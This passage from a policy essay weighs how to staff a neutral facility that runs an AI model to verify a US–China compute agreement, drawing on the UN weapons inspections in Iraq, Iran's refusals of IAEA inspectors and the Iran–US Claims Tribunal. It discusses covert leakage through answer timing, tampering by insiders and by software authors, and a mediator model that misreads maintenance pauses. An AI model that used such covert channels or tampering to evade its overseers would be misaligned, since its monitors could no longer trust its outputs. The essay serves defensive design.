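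Employing its own staff did not end the pressure on UNMOVIC or guarantee the staff's loyalty. In 2002 American diplomats sought the right for the Security Council's permanent members to send their own experts with the inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, wanted governments' intelligence but said the sharing must be "a one-way street". When his teams reached Baghdad, he admitted that he could not rule out spies among them, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an American advocacy group. UNMOVIC had found no banned stockpiles when the United States invaded in March 2003, before the inspections were finished. Duelfer later led the American search of Iraq, which found none either, so the inspectors seem to have been right.

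### Refusing inspectors by name

The IAEA employs its own inspectors, but a government can reject any of them. Under its agreement with the agency, Iran may object to an inspector when the agency proposes one or at any time afterwards, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's board can consider the matter.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said they made up about a third of the most experienced group working on Iran and included specialists in uranium enrichment. Iran said it was responding to Western governments' political use of the board. In November 2024 the agency could report only that Iran had agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors. Iran had also refused 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed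 sanctions.

Iran broke no rule by objecting, and the agency still had many inspectors, but a few refusals can remove much of the expertise that makes inspections useful.

The custodian's operators should certify only that a session ran properly, and officials who never touch the machines should decide what follows from a finding. In *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, Alvira (2026) draws a similar distinction between the agency's staff, who make technical assessments, and its board, whose decisions about non-compliance can be political. Alvira criticises Iran for blurring the two when it accused Director General Grossi of partiality in 2025. Separating the roles would make an attack on the operators less plausible, but it might not prevent one, because an accused government may not care which officials it blames.

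### The tribunal in The Hague

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the 1981 hostage agreement created, has nearly the composition that Khrushchev wanted. Iran appoints three judges and the United States three, and those six choose three more from other countries, or an outside official appoints them if the six cannot agree. Unlike Khrushchev's three secretaries, the judges decide by majority. Most cases go to a panel with one judge from each group.

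The judge from a third country often has the deciding vote on a panel, so he also attracts the parties' anger. In 1982 Iran tried and failed to remove a Swedish judge, Nils Mangård, from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal because it considered him biased. In September 1984 two Iranian judges physically attacked him in the tribunal's building. The president suspended hearings, and the United States formally challenged the two judges. Iran replaced them before the challenge was decided. Hearings resumed within months, and the tribunal has finished more than 3,900 cases in all.

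The tribunal probably survived for several reasons. The agreement already had a procedure for replacing judges, so nobody had to negotiate one after the attack. Money to pay American claimants was already in a security account outside Iran's control, and Iran had claims of its own, so a boycott might have cost Tehran more than it gained. In the disputed computing run, Beijing would lose nothing by walking out unless it had left a deposit.

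Majority voting also shaped the results. In 1983 the American judge Howard Holtzmann joined an award that he considered too small, because without his vote there would have been no majority and no award. Assessors cannot compromise in this way over whether a training run took place, as judges can over a sum of money.

### Five staffing rules

The two governments could choose among at least five rules for staffing the facility, or combine them.

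| Rule | Where states have used it | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each party | Korean armistice commission, Claims Tribunal | One side outvoting the other | Ties and walkouts |
| Only nationals of third countries | Third-country judges at the Claims Tribunal | Open loyalty to a party | Their governments and employers may depend on a party |
| Refusal of named people | IAEA inspections | Suspected spies | A party can remove the best experts |
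| Career staff | UNMOVIC | Dependence on a home government | Skills age, and a spy can still get a job |
| Pairs who must act together | Nuclear missile crews | One person acting alone | Either person can stop the work |

Two sides can easily agree to choose equal numbers of staff, but this arrangement led to tied votes on the Korean commission, where each side had nominated half the members. In Istanbul, any delegation on the mixed inspection teams could slow the grain ships.

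Limits on refusals could prevent much of the damage that Iran did. Suppose the custodian has 30 operators, ten of whom can investigate a misbehaving model, and each government may refuse three people. If both governments pick from the ten, as few as four could remain. If each may refuse only one of the ten, at least eight remain. The agreement should also bar new refusals once either side has asked for a session, or the side that expects to lose will use them to delay it.

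Requiring two operators for every action makes secret tampering much harder. If the custodian employs 15 operators, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of secretly working for Washington, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one does. With the two-operator rule, Washington needs at least two of the 15, and the chance that it has them is about 3.5 per cent. Pairing one American with one Chinese operator would be safer still, because Washington would have to recruit the Chinese operator. But pairs are expensive, because covering one post around the clock takes about ten people instead of five.

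Pairing operators from different countries works only if each understands what the other is doing. According to Gellman, the engineer who designed UNSCOM's relays told the commission so little about his work that he repeatedly clashed with its director of operations. A Chinese operator who watched an American colleague install software that only the American understood could verify very little about it.

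The best arrangement may be for career staff from third countries to run the facility while one engineer from each government observes, without access to the controls. Everyone would know whom the observers worked for, so their loyalty would do less harm than that of UNSCOM's technicians, who built its equipment. Either observer could demand a pause and an explanation, but the session would continue if one walked out.

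### Few people can run the model

The weapons inspectors sent to Iraq came from armies, laboratories and industries in many countries. Fewer people understand the largest AI models, and most of them work for American or Chinese companies. Many Swiss or Singaporean engineers could start a finished model, replace chips and watch for tampering, since these tasks are close to ordinary data-centre work. But the custodian would need somebody who has trained such models to explain, for example, why the mediator had begun treating maintenance pauses as attempts to hide something.

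The custodian would have to ask about employers, shareholdings and job offers as well as nationality, because a rule based on passports alone would miss many conflicts of interest. Abecassis and colleagues' count of leading researchers with ties to countries other than the United States and China presumably includes many foreigners at American companies. A Canadian who has spent five years at the mediator's developer and still owns its shares has more reason to defend the model than an American professor who has never worked there.

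The home states can also keep staff away. An American order like the one on Fable 5, which covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, could leave a custodian that hired only from third countries with no operators. Beijing could discourage its researchers from taking part. Press reports in 2025 described Chinese officials advising leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. The exemption from export rules that the custodian would need for its chips should therefore also cover its staff, by name or by post.

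Pay is another obstacle. UN salaries for professional staff follow those of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Hammarskjöld's objection to staff on loan also applies to staff lent by AI companies, because an engineer who hopes to return to the developer may hesitate to report a fault in its model. The custodian could pay former staff not to work for American or Chinese AI companies. Paying 20 engineers $500,000 a year for three years would cost $30 million. Finding 20 good engineers willing to fall three years behind in their field would probably be harder than finding the money.

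The custodian could avoid part of this problem by choosing a less advanced model such as Apertus, whose Swiss builders do not depend on an American developer for their careers.

### Assessors who stay behind

Some questions may still require people to examine the Chinese logs. Harack and colleagues propose assessors who examine the sensitive material, report a single yes-or-no finding and are then isolated so that they cannot pass on what they have seen. Juries and the cardinals who elect a pope are also isolated, but only until they decide, and mainly to protect them from outside influence.

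The logs could contain serious secrets. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that a future agreement might have to cover even that work. An American assessor who had read the logs of a site doing such work could not simply return home, because they would know its secrets.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but its timing can carry more. An assessor who could answer on any of 30 days could pass on almost five extra bits by choosing the day, perhaps by prior arrangement with Washington. The custodian should therefore announce every answer at an hour fixed in advance. It should also settle the exact question beforehand, such as whether the records for a particular forty-hour period show a training run above the limit, because "no" could otherwise mean either that the record is clean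 or that it is doubtful.

Isolating the assessors is harder than limiting their answers. The secrets might stay sensitive for years, and few people would volunteer to live in a compound for that long. A host state would also be uneasy about holding a foreigner who wanted to leave and had committed no crime. The governments would probably send intelligence officers or soldiers, who are used to such conditions but are hardly impartial. A shorter stay might be enough if the assessors saw only a few hours of logs with the names of sites and customers removed.

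The assessors would also give no reasons for their finding. Judges at the Claims Tribunal wrote opinions and dissents, so a government that lost could see why. Beijing would learn only that the assessors had answered "yes", which is little better than getting "breach" from a model. Including one Chinese assessor among the three would help if their answers were secret and the majority decided. Beijing would then know that its own assessor had seen the evidence, but not how that assessor had voted. Washington would have to accept the same arrangement when its own logs were examined.

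### Automating the operators

The custodian could also employ fewer people by automating their work. A program could check the keys, load the approved model, run the session, release the one-word finding and delete the logs. Khrushchev's objection to relying on one man's conscience would lose much of its force, because both governments could read the program beforehand and test it as often as they liked. Automation would also leave fewer staff who might act to protect their careers or be refused visas.

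Automation can move the opportunity for spying from a facility's staff to the people who build its systems. UNSCOM's radio relays spared inspectors the drive to collect tapes from its cameras, but according to Gellman, they also gave the technicians who designed them a place to hide antennas. If the developer's engineers, or its model, wrote the custodian's software, they would have a similar opportunity. Beijing would then worry less about who was on duty and more about who had written the code.

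Arguing over software is still better than arguing over operators, provided that the program is short. The two governments could spend a year examining a few thousand lines of code before any crisis, whereas operators act during one, when a single mistake or betrayal can decide the result. The governments could also apply Aarne and Petrie's idea of matched processors to the software, with American and Chinese engineers each writing a version from the same procedure. If the versions disagreed, engineers could usually trace the disagreement to a particular line, which nobody can do when two people's judgements differ.

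People would still have to do some of the work, such as replacing failed chips and judging alarms. If a program had to stop the session whenever a sensor went off, either government could easily end the session by setting one off. A person who decides that the alarm came from a passing lorry has the kind of discretion Hammarskjöld described. The agreement could require two operators and both watchers to sign such a decision, and treat the session as failed if they had not signed within a day. The parties could then repeat the session with the same sealed logs, so a false alarm would delay them without losing the evidence.
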